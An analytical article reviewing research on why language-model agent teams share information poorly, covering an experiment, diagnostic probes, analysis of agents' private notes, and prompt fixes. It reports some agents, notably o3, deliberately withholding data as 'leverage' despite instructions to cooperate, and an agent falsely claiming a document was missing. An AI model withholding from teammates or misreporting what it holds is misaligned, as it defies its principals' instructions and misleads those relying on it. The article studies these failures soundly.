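# Explicit protocols and small sharing rewards as fixes for weak cooperation among language-model agents

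## The sharing problem and the experiment that measures it

A language-model agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it reads a prompt containing its instructions and the history so far, then chooses messages to send and actions to take. Several agents can split a job and work as a team, as they can in Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how one session leads and hands out work, teammates claim items from a shared task list, and agents write directly to each other's mailboxes. The team feature is still experimental, and users have to switch it on.

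Each teammate has its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. If one agent works out why a test keeps failing, the others won't know until it tells them. Anthropic recommends teams mainly for work that the members can do independently, and a single session for work with many dependencies. Agents need to share more when the facts a job requires are scattered among them.

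An agent can often help a stuck teammate with little effort, by forwarding a document or adding a missing detail to a ticket. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, published in 2026 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, Yadav, Black and Sourbut tested whether language models share information when they lose nothing by doing so and their instructions tell them to cooperate. Quite often the models did not. Teams built on eight different models completed between 6% and 79% of the tasks that a simple scripted team completed. The researchers also tried two easy remedies. An explicit protocol gives agents written rules about when to ask, answer and submit, and a sharing bonus gives the sender a small reward for each piece of information delivered.

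### Free sharing and the prisoner's dilemma

Research on cooperation among language models has mostly used social dilemmas, games in which helping another player lowers the helper's own score. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on a version in which two players choose at the same time, in each round, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

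Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Because defecting earns more in both cases, game theorists say that it "strictly dominates" cooperation. Yet two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also describes a weak form of the game, in which defecting is never worse than cooperating and sometimes better.

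Free sharing, meaning passing on information when doing so does not directly change the sender's own score, does not meet even the weak condition. A selfish agent has no reason to share or withhold, so an instruction to help the group should be enough to make it share. Yadav and colleagues therefore regard the setting as a test of whether agents carry out a cooperative instruction at all when there is no strategic difficulty.

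### The environment

In the experiment, ten agents work in a fictional company for 20 rounds, each taking one turn per round in a random order that changes every round. The company's knowledge consists of 100 pieces of information, each with a name like "Region 5 market data" and a number as its true value. Every agent starts with its own set of ten.

Each agent always has two open tasks. Each task requires four pieces chosen at random from the 100, and the agent can submit it only when it holds all four. The environment then replaces each submitted task with a new one. Agents can rarely complete tasks with only the pieces they start with. An agent that starts with ten pieces has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of holding all four that a given task needs.

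Agents can easily find the right teammate because a public directory shows who currently holds which pieces. Messages are free and unlimited. The sender keeps its copy of any piece it sends, so the pieces spread through the team over a run.

Agents can also lie by changing the value of a piece before passing it on. A task completed with altered data brings in only half the usual revenue, and the agent that submitted it bears the whole loss. Sending a piece doesn't affect the sender's revenue, whether the value is true or false.

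Yadav and colleagues describe the incentives with two quantities. The first is an agent's own revenue:

R_i = r × (number of tasks that agent i submits), with r = $10,000 per task.

(Their formula allows an agent at most one submission per round. Their prompt allows several, and the count above follows the prompt.) The second is the revenue of the whole group:

W = R_1 + R_2 + … + R_10.

The prompt tells every agent to maximise W and to cooperate with the others. If agent 2 sends agent 4 the last piece that agent 4 needs for a task, R_4 and W each rise by $10,000, but R_2 does not change. Yadav and colleagues use the term "instruction-utility gap" for this difference between the group goal an agent is told to pursue and its own score, which sharing does not change.

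The "utility" R_i reaches an agent only as text, on a "revenue board" in the prompt that lists what each agent has earned so far. No model gains anything from R_i. Yadav and colleagues describe an agent's own revenue as a hypothetical objective that the agent might act on instead of the one in its instructions.

They also argue that their results probably understate the problem, since real teams face message costs and competing incentives that the experiment leaves out. That is plausible, but the experiment removes only the cost of sharing, not everything that might suggest rivalry. The revenue board invites comparison, and an agent that treats the exercise as a contest has a reason to withhold, because every piece it shares helps a rival move up the board. Twenty rounds also leave room for bargaining. An agent may expect teammates to answer only those who have something to offer, so holding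 a piece back could help it later, even though withholding is neutral in itself. Every agent also reads in its prompt that the others can falsify data.

### One task from request to submission

Yadav and colleagues print a sample prompt from round 12 of a run. In it, agent 4 has to combine four pieces of information: Region 5 market data, Region 12 market data, Q2 sales data and an analysis of customer segment 8. Its inventory lists the Region 12 data and the segment analysis. The directory lists agents 2, 5 and 10 as having the Region 5 data, and agents 1, 3, 5 and 8 as having the Q2 data.

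On its turn, agent 4 should message all of these holders to ask for their pieces, which it can do alongside any other actions that turn. Each holder sees the request on its own turn and can reply by sending the piece with its value. Agent 4 needs only one truthful copy of each piece. On its next turn, it has all four pieces in its inventory and submits the task by listing them. It earns $10,000, gets a new task, and starts asking again.

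In the sample, agent 4 has asked agent 5 for the Region 5 data three times and agent 10 twice, and still does not have it. It has also tried to submit a task without the data, and the system rejected the attempt.

### What a score of 100% means

The number of finished tasks is hard to interpret without a baseline, so Yadav and colleagues ran a scripted team that always follows the obvious strategy. It asks every listed holder for every missing piece, answers every request truthfully, and submits each task once it is complete.

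The expected score of such a team is easy to derive. An agent asks in one round and submits in the next. It gives all its actions for a turn in a single response, so it apparently cannot ask for the pieces of a replacement task in the same turn in which it submits the old one. Each pair of rounds then yields one finished batch of open tasks per agent. With N agents, L open tasks each and T rounds, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

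N · L · ⌊T/2⌋ = 10 · 2 · 10 = 200 tasks.

The scripted team completed 204 tasks, give or take 2.3. Yadav and colleagues attribute the small surplus over the prediction to the spread of copies, because late in a run an agent sometimes already has every piece of a new task and doesn't need to ask for any. Their other runs fit that explanation, since the surplus grows with time. The team completed 100 tasks in 10 rounds and 314 in 30, against predictions of 100 and 300. The perfect-play score of 204 tasks counts as 100% in all the results below.

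It is a useful mark, but "perfect" promises too much. The scripted team waits for requests, and the waiting takes up half its turns. Suppose instead that in round 1 every agent sends all ten of its pieces to all nine teammates. From round 2 on, everyone holds all 100 pieces and can submit both open tasks on every turn. Over the remaining 19 rounds that makes

10 × 2 × 19 = 380 tasks,

plus a few more from agents that move late in round 1 and already hold most of the pieces by then. It would not even take more traffic. The mass mailing comes to 900 transfers, and the scripted team, at 7.7 messages per task, exchanges about 1,570 messages in a run.

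The figure of 380 is derived from the stated rules, not from a measured run. The rules do seem to allow the mass mailing, because they set no limit on sending and Yadav and colleagues count unrequested deliveries as helpful. But the prompt describes sending as something an agent does for "an agent who requested it", and it says that agents must request information to get it. A model that takes this literally will wait for requests, as the script does. So 204 is a reasonable standard for a team that follows the prompt's description, but a low one for a team that sends everything the rules allow.

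The figure of 204 may also be slightly too high for a team that actually takes turns, because a holder that moves before the asker in one round and after it in the next will see the request too late to answer in time. With a random order, any given holder has a one in four chance of doing so. Early in a run, when each piece has only one holder, this alone should delay about half of all tasks by a round. The scripted team shows no sign of these delays and scored exactly 100 in ten-round runs, with the tasks perfectly evenly spread, presumably because the system handles both its requests and its replies automatically. If the language models did face the delays, the best of them were closer to what careful asking and answering can achieve than their percentages suggest.

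This doesn't change the order of the models, since they all have the same denominator, but it does affect how to interpret their scores. The best model's 161 tasks are 79% of 204 but 42% of 380.

### How eight models scored

Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. The same model ran all ten agents in a team, and each team played five times. Besides finished tasks, the table gives three measures. The response rate is the number of truthful deliveries as a percentage of requests received, so unrequested deliveries can push it above 100%. Pipeline efficiency is the share of submittable tasks that an agent submitted. Messages per task counts both requests and deliveries.

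| Model | Tasks completed | Share of perfect-play score | Response rate | Pipeline efficiency | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% | 3.5 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% | 10.6 |
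| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% | 5.0 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% | 24.0 |
| Scripted team | 204.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.7 |

Results differ greatly between models, even though the task has an obvious solution. A team of ten GPT-4.1-mini agents finished about 12 tasks in 20 rounds, little more than one per agent, and divided them very unevenly. Its Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one agent has everything), was 0.44, compared with 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 completed about a fifth as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro and sent 29 messages per completed task, nine times as many.

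The o3-mini agents answered almost every request and submitted almost every task they could, but the team reached only half of the perfect-play score. The mismatch probably arises because neither measure accounts for requests that nobody made. An agent that asks for too little, or asks late, does not lower its teammates' response rate, and a task that never becomes ready does not lower pipeline efficiency. A team can therefore score high on both measures while mostly idle.

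A low total can therefore result from two kinds of failure. In a cooperation failure, an agent could help a teammate but withholds, delays or falsifies the information. In a competence failure, an agent does not ask for what it needs or does not finish work it could finish. The baseline totals reflect both kinds, and separating them required a further experiment.

Some of the totals are less certain than the table suggests. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini, an appendix to the paper gives different averages for the same 20-round set-up, 84.4 and 75.2, with margins of more than 30 tasks either way. Their results also varied with the length of the run. DeepSeek-R1 reached 76% of the scripted team's score in 10 rounds, 46% in 20 and 68% in 30, while GPT-5-mini fell from 66% in 10 rounds to 39% in 20 and 30. Yadav and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's share as stable across run lengths, which is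 hard to reconcile with the drop at 20 rounds. The results at the two ends of the table are more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed between 77% and 83% at all three lengths, and GPT-4.1-mini finished 10 to 12 tasks however many rounds it had.

### Does a more capable model share more?

The title *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* comes largely from a comparison of two related OpenAI models. The stronger model, o3, completed a third as many tasks as o3-mini. Across all eight models, Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of r = 0.16 (p = 0.71) between the number of tasks completed and ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

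Eight data points are weak evidence. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval for the correlation from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the relationship could be strongly positive or fairly strongly negative. The o3 pair is enough to show that a higher-rated model does not always make a better team. The comparison also uses finished tasks, which depend on competence as well as willingness to share. The finding is therefore about team output, and Yadav and colleagues go further than it supports when they write that "capability does not predict cooperation".

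Affonso offers a wider and newer comparison, in a setting where helping lowers the helper's own payoff. Across 25 models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company had trained a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation, and Affonso concludes that users cannot predict how cooperative a model will be from capability benchmarks. Within a single company's range, however, the larger models often cooperated more. Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, while its two small Haiku models did so about 40% of the time. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini only 6%. This is the opposite of the pattern for o3 and o3-mini. A model's willingness to cooperate when doing so lowers its own payoff may be a different trait from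 its willingness to share when it loses nothing, and a leaderboard is a poor basis for predicting either one.

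## Finding out whether agents are unwilling or unable to cooperate

Cooperation failures and competence failures call for different remedies, but a low total does not show a builder which kind a team has. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues took over part of the agents' work and measured how the output changed. Their experiments amount to a procedure with three probes, and a builder compares each of them with an ordinary run of the same team:

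1. Automate the requests. In every round, the system asks every listed holder for every piece that an agent's tasks still lack. The agents decide whether to answer. If output stays low, they are probably failing to share.
2. Automate the replies. The system answers every request truthfully, and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit. If output stays low, they are probably asking or submitting badly.
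3. Hide scores and history. The agents do everything themselves, but their prompts no longer show what teammates have earned or some of what happened earlier. If output rises, something in the hidden text was holding the team back.

### Automating one side of the exchange

The results for automatic requests and automatic replies, as shares of the perfect-play score, are as follows.

| Model | Ordinary run | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Published diagnosis |
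|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | Cooperation failure |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | Cooperation failure |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | Cooperation failure |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | Both |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | Both |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | Some competence failure |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | Some competence failure |
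| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | None stated |

Yadav and colleagues treat the score with automatic requests as a measure of cooperation and the score with automatic replies as a measure of competence. On that reading, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini can ask and submit, since they score above 90% when replies are automatic, but they don't share, since they score below 20% when requests are automatic. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro share nearly everything when asked, but lose some output because they ask incompletely or late.

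The diagnosis is convincing for o3. Automating its requests made no difference, while automating its replies multiplied its output by more than five. Messages per task fell from 29.0 to 4.2, so most of its earlier messages were probably repeated requests and haggling over pieces that never came. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, although the published summary leaves it out. Automatic requests nearly tripled its output and automatic replies didn't improve it, so its agents reply well but are bad at making requests. DeepSeek-R1's two scores are too uncertain to rank because each has a margin of 30 tasks either way.

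### What else the automatic requests changed

Yadav and colleagues write that when requests are automatic, any shortfall comes from agents withholding, delaying or altering values. That explanation fits o3-mini's 17.2% only if the figure is considered alone. The ordinary o3-mini team finished 102.8 tasks, for which its agents must have sent each other a few hundred pieces, while the team with automatic requests finished about 35. GPT-5-mini fell from 78.7 tasks to 38.0. A fixed unwillingness to share would hold output down in both conditions, so automating the requests should leave the total unchanged, as it did for o3, or raise it. Instead, the automation seems to have made the o3-mini and GPT-5-mini agents less willing or less able to answer.

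The automatic requests may simply have overwhelmed the agents. At the start of a run, the team's 20 open tasks need 80 pieces, and the agents lack about 72 of them, so each agent receives about seven requests per round. The number grows as copies spread, because the system sends a request to every agent holding a needed piece, and it repeats unanswered requests in the next round.

The automatic requests may also have reduced sharing, because an agent that writes its own request can give a reason or offer a piece in return. GPT-5-mini's agents did propose swaps. If a model shares readily in an exchange but reluctantly otherwise, it will share less in response to a bare request from the system. That reluctance would still be a cooperation failure, but a narrower one than refusing to share.

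Yadav and colleagues tested neither explanation. A builder could test both in separate runs, one limiting the automatic requests to one holder per piece and the other sending them in wording taken from the model's own earlier requests.

The response rate doesn't settle the matter. GPT-5-mini answered 45.4% of requests in ordinary runs and 65.0% with automatic requests, while its output halved. For o3-mini the rate fell from 94.6% to 76.5%, which looks too small a drop to explain the loss. Suppose that each request has an independent 76.5% chance of an answer and that unanswered requests go out again a round later. All the pieces for a task then arrive after about 1.9 rounds on average instead of one. Submission takes one more round, so the team should finish about

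10 × 2 × 20 / 2.9 ≈ 140 tasks,

four times as many as it did.

The missing answers may have come from a few agents, which would reconcile the figures. If two agents in ten never reply, more than half of early tasks include a piece that only they hold, and each of those tasks takes up a place on an agent's list for the rest of the run. An average response rate does not show this, so a builder should compute the rate for each agent.

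A low response rate can also result from badly made requests. DeepSeek-R1 answered 52.0% of requests in ordinary runs and 95.7% when the system wrote the requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 65.9% to 93.8%. The instructions hadn't made these agents more generous. Most likely, the automatic requests asked the right holders for the right pieces, and many of the agents' own requests didn't.

Pipeline efficiency has a similar weakness. Yadav and colleagues present it as independent of cooperation, yet o3's figure rose from 44.6% to 100% when the system took over the replies, even though the agents still did all the submitting. With automatic requests, o3's figure was 42.6% and o3-mini's was 60.7%. Those agents were failing to submit finished work, which is not withholding, so some of the shortfall attributed to cooperation in the published interpretation has another cause.

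The figure of 44.6% cannot be right under the published definition. A task leaves an agent's list only when the agent submits it, so at most 20 tasks across the team can be ready but unsubmitted when a run ends. A team that submitted 34.4 tasks therefore had at most 54.4 ready tasks over the whole run, which puts its pipeline efficiency at 63% or higher. Perhaps the software counts a ready task again in every round that it waits. In the comparison of run lengths, the column with the same name shows the number of finished tasks divided by the 200 that the formula predicts for 20 rounds. A builder who wants to study submission should instead count the turns each ready task waits, or automate submission as a further probe.

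### What the agents wrote about their plans

The prompt requires every agent to add a "private thoughts" note to each response explaining its strategy for the turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes, from 45 runs, for phrases that suggest an intention not to cooperate. They looked for plain statements of withholding, mentions of leverage or bargaining chips, decisions to put the agent's own tasks first, and conditions such as waiting for replies before sending anything. Such conditions also appear in harmless remarks about pending requests, so the researchers excluded them from a stricter measure called "hard defection".

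By that measure, 39.3% of o3's notes contained hard defection, against 8.1% for GPT-5-mini, 2.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.3% or less for the other five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had none. Market terms such as "trade" and "leverage" were also most common for o3, at 27 per thousand words, followed by GPT-5-mini at 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than one per thousand. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", whereas a Gemini agent planned to answer its teammates' requests first "to build goodwill".

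Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models they had diagnosed with cooperation failures were withholding deliberately. The notes support this for o3 and, more weakly, for GPT-5-mini. They don't support it for o3-mini, which has the same diagnosis but used hard-defection language in only 0.1% of its notes. Unusually cooperative runs can't explain that low figure, because the o3-mini teams whose notes were analyzed finished only 27.2 tasks per run, compared with 102.8 in the main results.

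The task counts in the table of notes differ from those in the main results. DeepSeek-R1 has 156.4 tasks per run in the notes table and 93.5 in the main results, and GPT-5-mini has 113.6 and 78.7. The notes therefore seem to come at least partly from other runs, possibly under other conditions, so they cannot directly explain the baseline scores.

It is also unclear whether the notes describe the agents' reasons. Yadav and colleagues call them reasoning that agents produce before choosing actions, but acknowledge that such text may rationalise a choice instead of determining it. The prompt's response format strengthens this concern because it puts the private thoughts after the list of actions, so a model that follows it has already written its actions when it starts to explain them. The notes could still influence later behaviour, since the agent rereads them in the following rounds. Rereading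 also means the counts are not independent, because an agent that writes "leverage" once sees the word again for the rest of the run.

Yadav and colleagues also describe the market language as spontaneous, but their appendix gives some reason to doubt this. In the sample prompt from round 12, one agent asks what another can offer in exchange, and a public message promises to "trade generously". If the prompt is a record of a real run, the models may have produced this language themselves. It could also be an illustration written by hand, which would explain why agent 4 receives the Q2 sales data twice in its log but still lacks them in its inventory. The general prompt template also has a slot for an "exchange section", with no indication of what goes into it. A reader therefore can't tell how much trading language the agents saw before they used any.

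A simpler misunderstanding may explain some of the withholding. The printed instructions never mention that senders keep their copies, and they describe sending as a way to "transfer" information. One o3 agent wrote that it would wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". An agent that believes it loses what it sends has good reason to be cautious. It could find out otherwise by checking its inventory after a transfer, but the experiment doesn't show whether o3's agents did. Before concluding that a model is unwilling to share without a reward, a builder should test it with one sentence added to the prompt, such as "You keep a copy of everything you send".

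Keyword counts have also misled in the other direction. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the written reasoning of models playing repeated social dilemmas. Some of the more capable models, including Llama-3.3-70B, mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning but went on cooperating, so mentioning defection doesn't show that a model plans to defect. Yadav and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing narrower phrases, but the phrases still need to be compared with what the same agent then did with the piece in question.

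The probes and notes together make a good case that o3 withheld information, though it may not have understood that sharing was free. The case is less certain for GPT-5-mini, which Yadav and colleagues describe as limited by competence when they discuss its response to an explicit protocol. The cause of o3-mini's weak cooperation is unclear. GPT-4.1-mini, which they class as weak in both cooperation and competence, seems mainly unable to carry out the procedure. Its agents answered 77% of requests in ordinary runs, and the team finished only 29 tasks even when replies were guaranteed.

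### Hiding scores and history

To test whether the revenue board provokes rivalry, Yadav and colleagues limited what the teams could see by removing the board, the public system messages and each agent's private thoughts from earlier rounds.

GPT-4.1-mini had the largest relative gain, 113.6%, but it started so low that this was only 13 more tasks. GPT-5-mini gained 38 tasks (48.8%), o3-mini 30 (29.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 about 25 (26.2%). The two Gemini models hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 15.0%, from 132.0 tasks to 112.2, which Yadav and colleagues suggest is because stronger cooperators rely on public signals of progress. But the fall could be noise, since the margins of error on the two averages, 9.6 and 21.9 tasks, together exceed the difference of about 20.

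o3's agents wrote more about leverage than any others, so if rivalry over the revenue board caused their withholding, hiding the board should have helped them greatly. They went from 34.4 tasks to 42.0, a gain of 7.6, which is smaller than the margin of 12.6 on the second figure. Unless the three removals had opposing effects that cancelled out, none of them took away the main cause of o3's poor results.

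Where output rose, the cause is unclear because the experiment hid three items from the prompt at once. GPT-5-mini may have improved because it stopped comparing itself with its teammates, because it stopped rereading its own plans to bargain, or because it coped better with a shorter prompt. If Claude Sonnet 4 really got worse, the cause may have been losing its own notes rather than the public signals. The experiment tested two of the eight possible combinations of these items, all shown and all hidden. Removing one item at a time would need three more versions of the prompt, or 15 more runs per model at five runs each, and would separate most of these explanations. Finding out whether the items interact would take all eight versions.

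With limited visibility, agents could still read their messages and the list of their past actions, so they knew who had ignored them. In the sample prompt, agent 4 notes that one teammate "seems cooperative" and that another no longer responds. An agent that has asked for the same piece three times without getting it might well become less helpful.

Liu and colleagues had seven open models play four repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw the last two rounds and in 20.6% when it saw the last 80. Cooperation was often low without any history too, with players mostly defecting in the public goods and trust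 games. In the settings where longer memory reduced cooperation, players usually cooperated most when they could see between one and five past rounds.

A longer history makes the prompt longer and adds more past defections, and either could reduce cooperation. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the trust game in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. The prompt stayed as long as before, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, rising from 6.9% to 97.4% in one of them. The more real rounds they left in, the smaller the recovery was. Most of the decline therefore came from the content of the history rather than its length.

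In another comparison, they let the models answer without writing out their reasoning first, and cooperation usually held up better. In the most extreme case, with 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without written reasoning and in 6.9% of rounds with it. This is relevant to the teams of Yadav and colleagues, whose agents had to write down a strategy on every turn. Limited visibility hid the agents' old notes but still required them to write new ones.

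A player who sees many defections in these games has good reason to protect itself. That reason is missing when sharing is free, so a bad history might do less harm in the sharing experiment. The experiment can still use the same method, which is to keep the prompt the same length, change one kind of content, and see whether the agents behave differently.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes requiring such tests from anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. They would save the state of the run at that point, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. In the sharing experiment, for example, they would save a run at round 10 and continue it twice, once with the real messages and once with the refusals replaced by neutral messages of the same length.

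It is easy to leave something out when saving a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of an agent test in which tools fail at random. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at a low failure rate and in 20 at a higher one. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed all the differences. The sharing experiment draws its turn order and new tasks at random, so its snapshots need the generator's position too. Language models also often give different answers to the same prompt, so a builder should continue each version several times and compare the averages.

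### Diagnosing from transcripts

Many builders have only the transcripts of a failed team. For them, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Cemri, Pan and colleagues derived it from a close reading of 150 transcripts. Expert annotators who applied it agreed well, with a κ of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's full dataset has more than 1,600 labelled transcripts from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams.

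Three of the labels relate to sharing. Of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded, 0.85% were withholding information, 6.8% were failing to ask for clarification, and 13.2% were a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions. At face value, failing to ask was eight times as common as withholding. The low rate of withholding seems at odds with Yadav and colleagues' diagnosis of withholding in three out of eight models.

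Part of the difference probably comes from how the teams are set up. Many of these frameworks give agents fixed roles and pass work along a set route, so an agent has fewer chances to withhold anything. But withholding is also hard to see in a transcript, because a reader can notice a missing message only by knowing what the agent held and who needed it. Yadav and colleagues could check this against their public directory, but few real teams have one.

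Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* They examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files. In one legal case, an agent said that an expert report had not been provided, but a teammate it had never contacted had the report. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outside observer can't distinguish such a false claim from deliberate deception without logs of what each agent did and could access.

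The runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues also show how easily the wording of a task can produce a competence failure. Agents with a full directory of their teammates often contacted nobody, but did when the task description named the documents that others held. A builder who sees too few requests should therefore check the task description before blaming the model. The researchers present their findings as evidence of which failures occur, not of how often they occur.

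Even an accurate label may not identify the cause of a failure. Cemri and colleagues warn that the same visible symptom can have different causes, and they found failures of checking in many runs that succeeded. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite this as an example of their general objection that a label assigned from a finished transcript cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. Careful readers may also disagree about a cause without any of them being wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents evidence that many team failures have several plausible causes, and recommends sampling a model's diagnosis many times instead of asking for one root cause.

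Another option is to ask the agents themselves. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, had each member of a failed team review its own conduct and then vote privately on which part of the system was at fault. This beat a single outside model reading the whole record in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of cases, by up to 50 percentage points. The advantage depended on the agents judging independently. When they read each other's assessments before voting, they tended to blame the same part, often the wrong one, and letting them question each other didn't fix this. The cases tested whether agents could find the faulty component, not whether they would admit to holding something back, so such a vote is a better guide to competence failures than to unwillingness.

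Transcripts are most useful for deciding what to test. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes an open-source tool that automates the testing. It returns to a suspected step, has the agent decide again, continues the run from there, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the tool has so far been validated on only two artificial examples with known causes.

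Most of the symptoms in this section fit more than one cause. The checks in the last column are meant to tell them apart.

| Symptom | Probable cause | Confirming probe |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays low with automatic requests but is nearly perfect with automatic replies (o3) | Agents withhold pieces, or believe that they lose what they send | State in the prompt that senders keep a copy; if nothing changes, add a small sharing bonus |
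| Output rises with automatic requests but not with automatic replies (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Agents ask too little, too late or in the wrong place | Compare each agent's requests with the directory, round by round |
| Output falls below the ordinary level with automatic requests (o3-mini, GPT-5-mini) | Too many requests, or the loss of a chance to exchange | Ask only one holder per piece; separately, use the model's own wording |
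| Output is low with either side automated (GPT-4.1-mini) | Agents cannot follow the rules or the message format | Count rejected actions; give one agent all the pieces and see whether it submits |
| The average response rate is high but few tasks become ready | A few silent agents block many tasks | Compute the response rate for each agent |
| Ready tasks wait for several turns | Agents lose track of their own work | Automate submission |
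| Agents write about leverage and trading | Deliberate bargaining, or repetition of language in the prompt | Continue from a saved state with the trading talk replaced by neutral text of equal length |
| Output rises when scores and history are hidden | Rivalry, a record of refusals, or a long prompt | Hide one item at a time, and replace it with neutral text of equal length |
| An agent reports that information is missing when a teammate has it | The agent never asked, the teammate refused, or the report is a lie | Check the logs for a request and a reply |

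## Giving agents explicit rules for asking, answering and submitting

The cheapest remedy for a team that shares too little is a change to its prompt. In the ordinary runs, the prompt told agents to maximise the group's revenue and to cooperate, and left them to work out what that meant on each turn. Yadav and colleagues added three rules under the heading "Optimal Policy". In slightly different words, they are:

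1. Ask the agents who have it for all the information you need.
2. Send information to the agents who asked you for it.
3. Submit each task as soon as you have what it requires.

The rules don't change any payoffs, so if they change an agent's behaviour, they do so by changing how it interprets its instructions. An agent given only the general goal has to infer that revenue grows when teammates finish tasks, that teammates can't finish without its pieces, and that it should therefore send them, whereas the protocol includes an explicit instruction to send them.

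The explicit protocol also removes doubt about whether an agent should answer requests. The standard prompt already says that when someone requests information, the agent should use the "send_information" command to transfer it. But a model could interpret that as an explanation of what the command does, which is a much less plausible reading of the protocol's second rule.

The protocol might also change what agents expect of each other, since bargaining has little point if teammates will answer anyway. Agents can't tell from the three rules alone that their teammates were given them too, but a builder can add a sentence telling them so.

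### An earlier prompt that supplied the answer

This kind of prompt has a precedent in research on social dilemmas. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had five agents share a resource that grows back, such as the fish in a lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons, and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month. If the stock is h and the group catches x, the stock recovers only if

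2(h − x) ≥ h,

so the group can safely take half. From a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Several models exhausted the resource in the first month, and the best one, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full 12 months in only 53% of its runs.

Piatti and colleagues then told each agent, in one sentence added to its memory, that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. They based the sentence on a test from moral philosophy, in which you judge an action by asking, "What if everybody does that?" Adding it lengthened survival by four months on average and raised each agent's total harvest by 29 units.

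Besides inviting moral reflection, it also contained the sustainable amount, which the agents otherwise had to calculate. Models that chose a harvest on their own picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, so being given the amount may have helped as much as the moral principle.

The same question applies to sharing, even though it involves no sacrifice. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything. If every agent did that, none would send anything, and a prompt could include this point. Yadav and colleagues didn't test such a prompt.

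### Results for the eight models

Every team finished more tasks with the protocol, but the gains ranged from 4 to 78 tasks. The arrows in the table point from the results of the ordinary runs to the results with the protocol.

| Model | Tasks completed | Change | Share of perfect-play score with protocol | Response rate | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 → 156.8 | +99.3% | 76.9% | 45.4% → 62.0% | 10.6 → 3.3 |
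| o3 | 34.4 → 62.8 | +82.6% | 30.8% | 60.1% → 56.5% | 29.0 → 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 → 166.4 | +78.0% | 81.6% | 52.0% → 56.9% | 10.3 → 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 → 19.4 | +64.4% | 9.5% | 77.0% → 80.1% | 24.0 → 13.3 |
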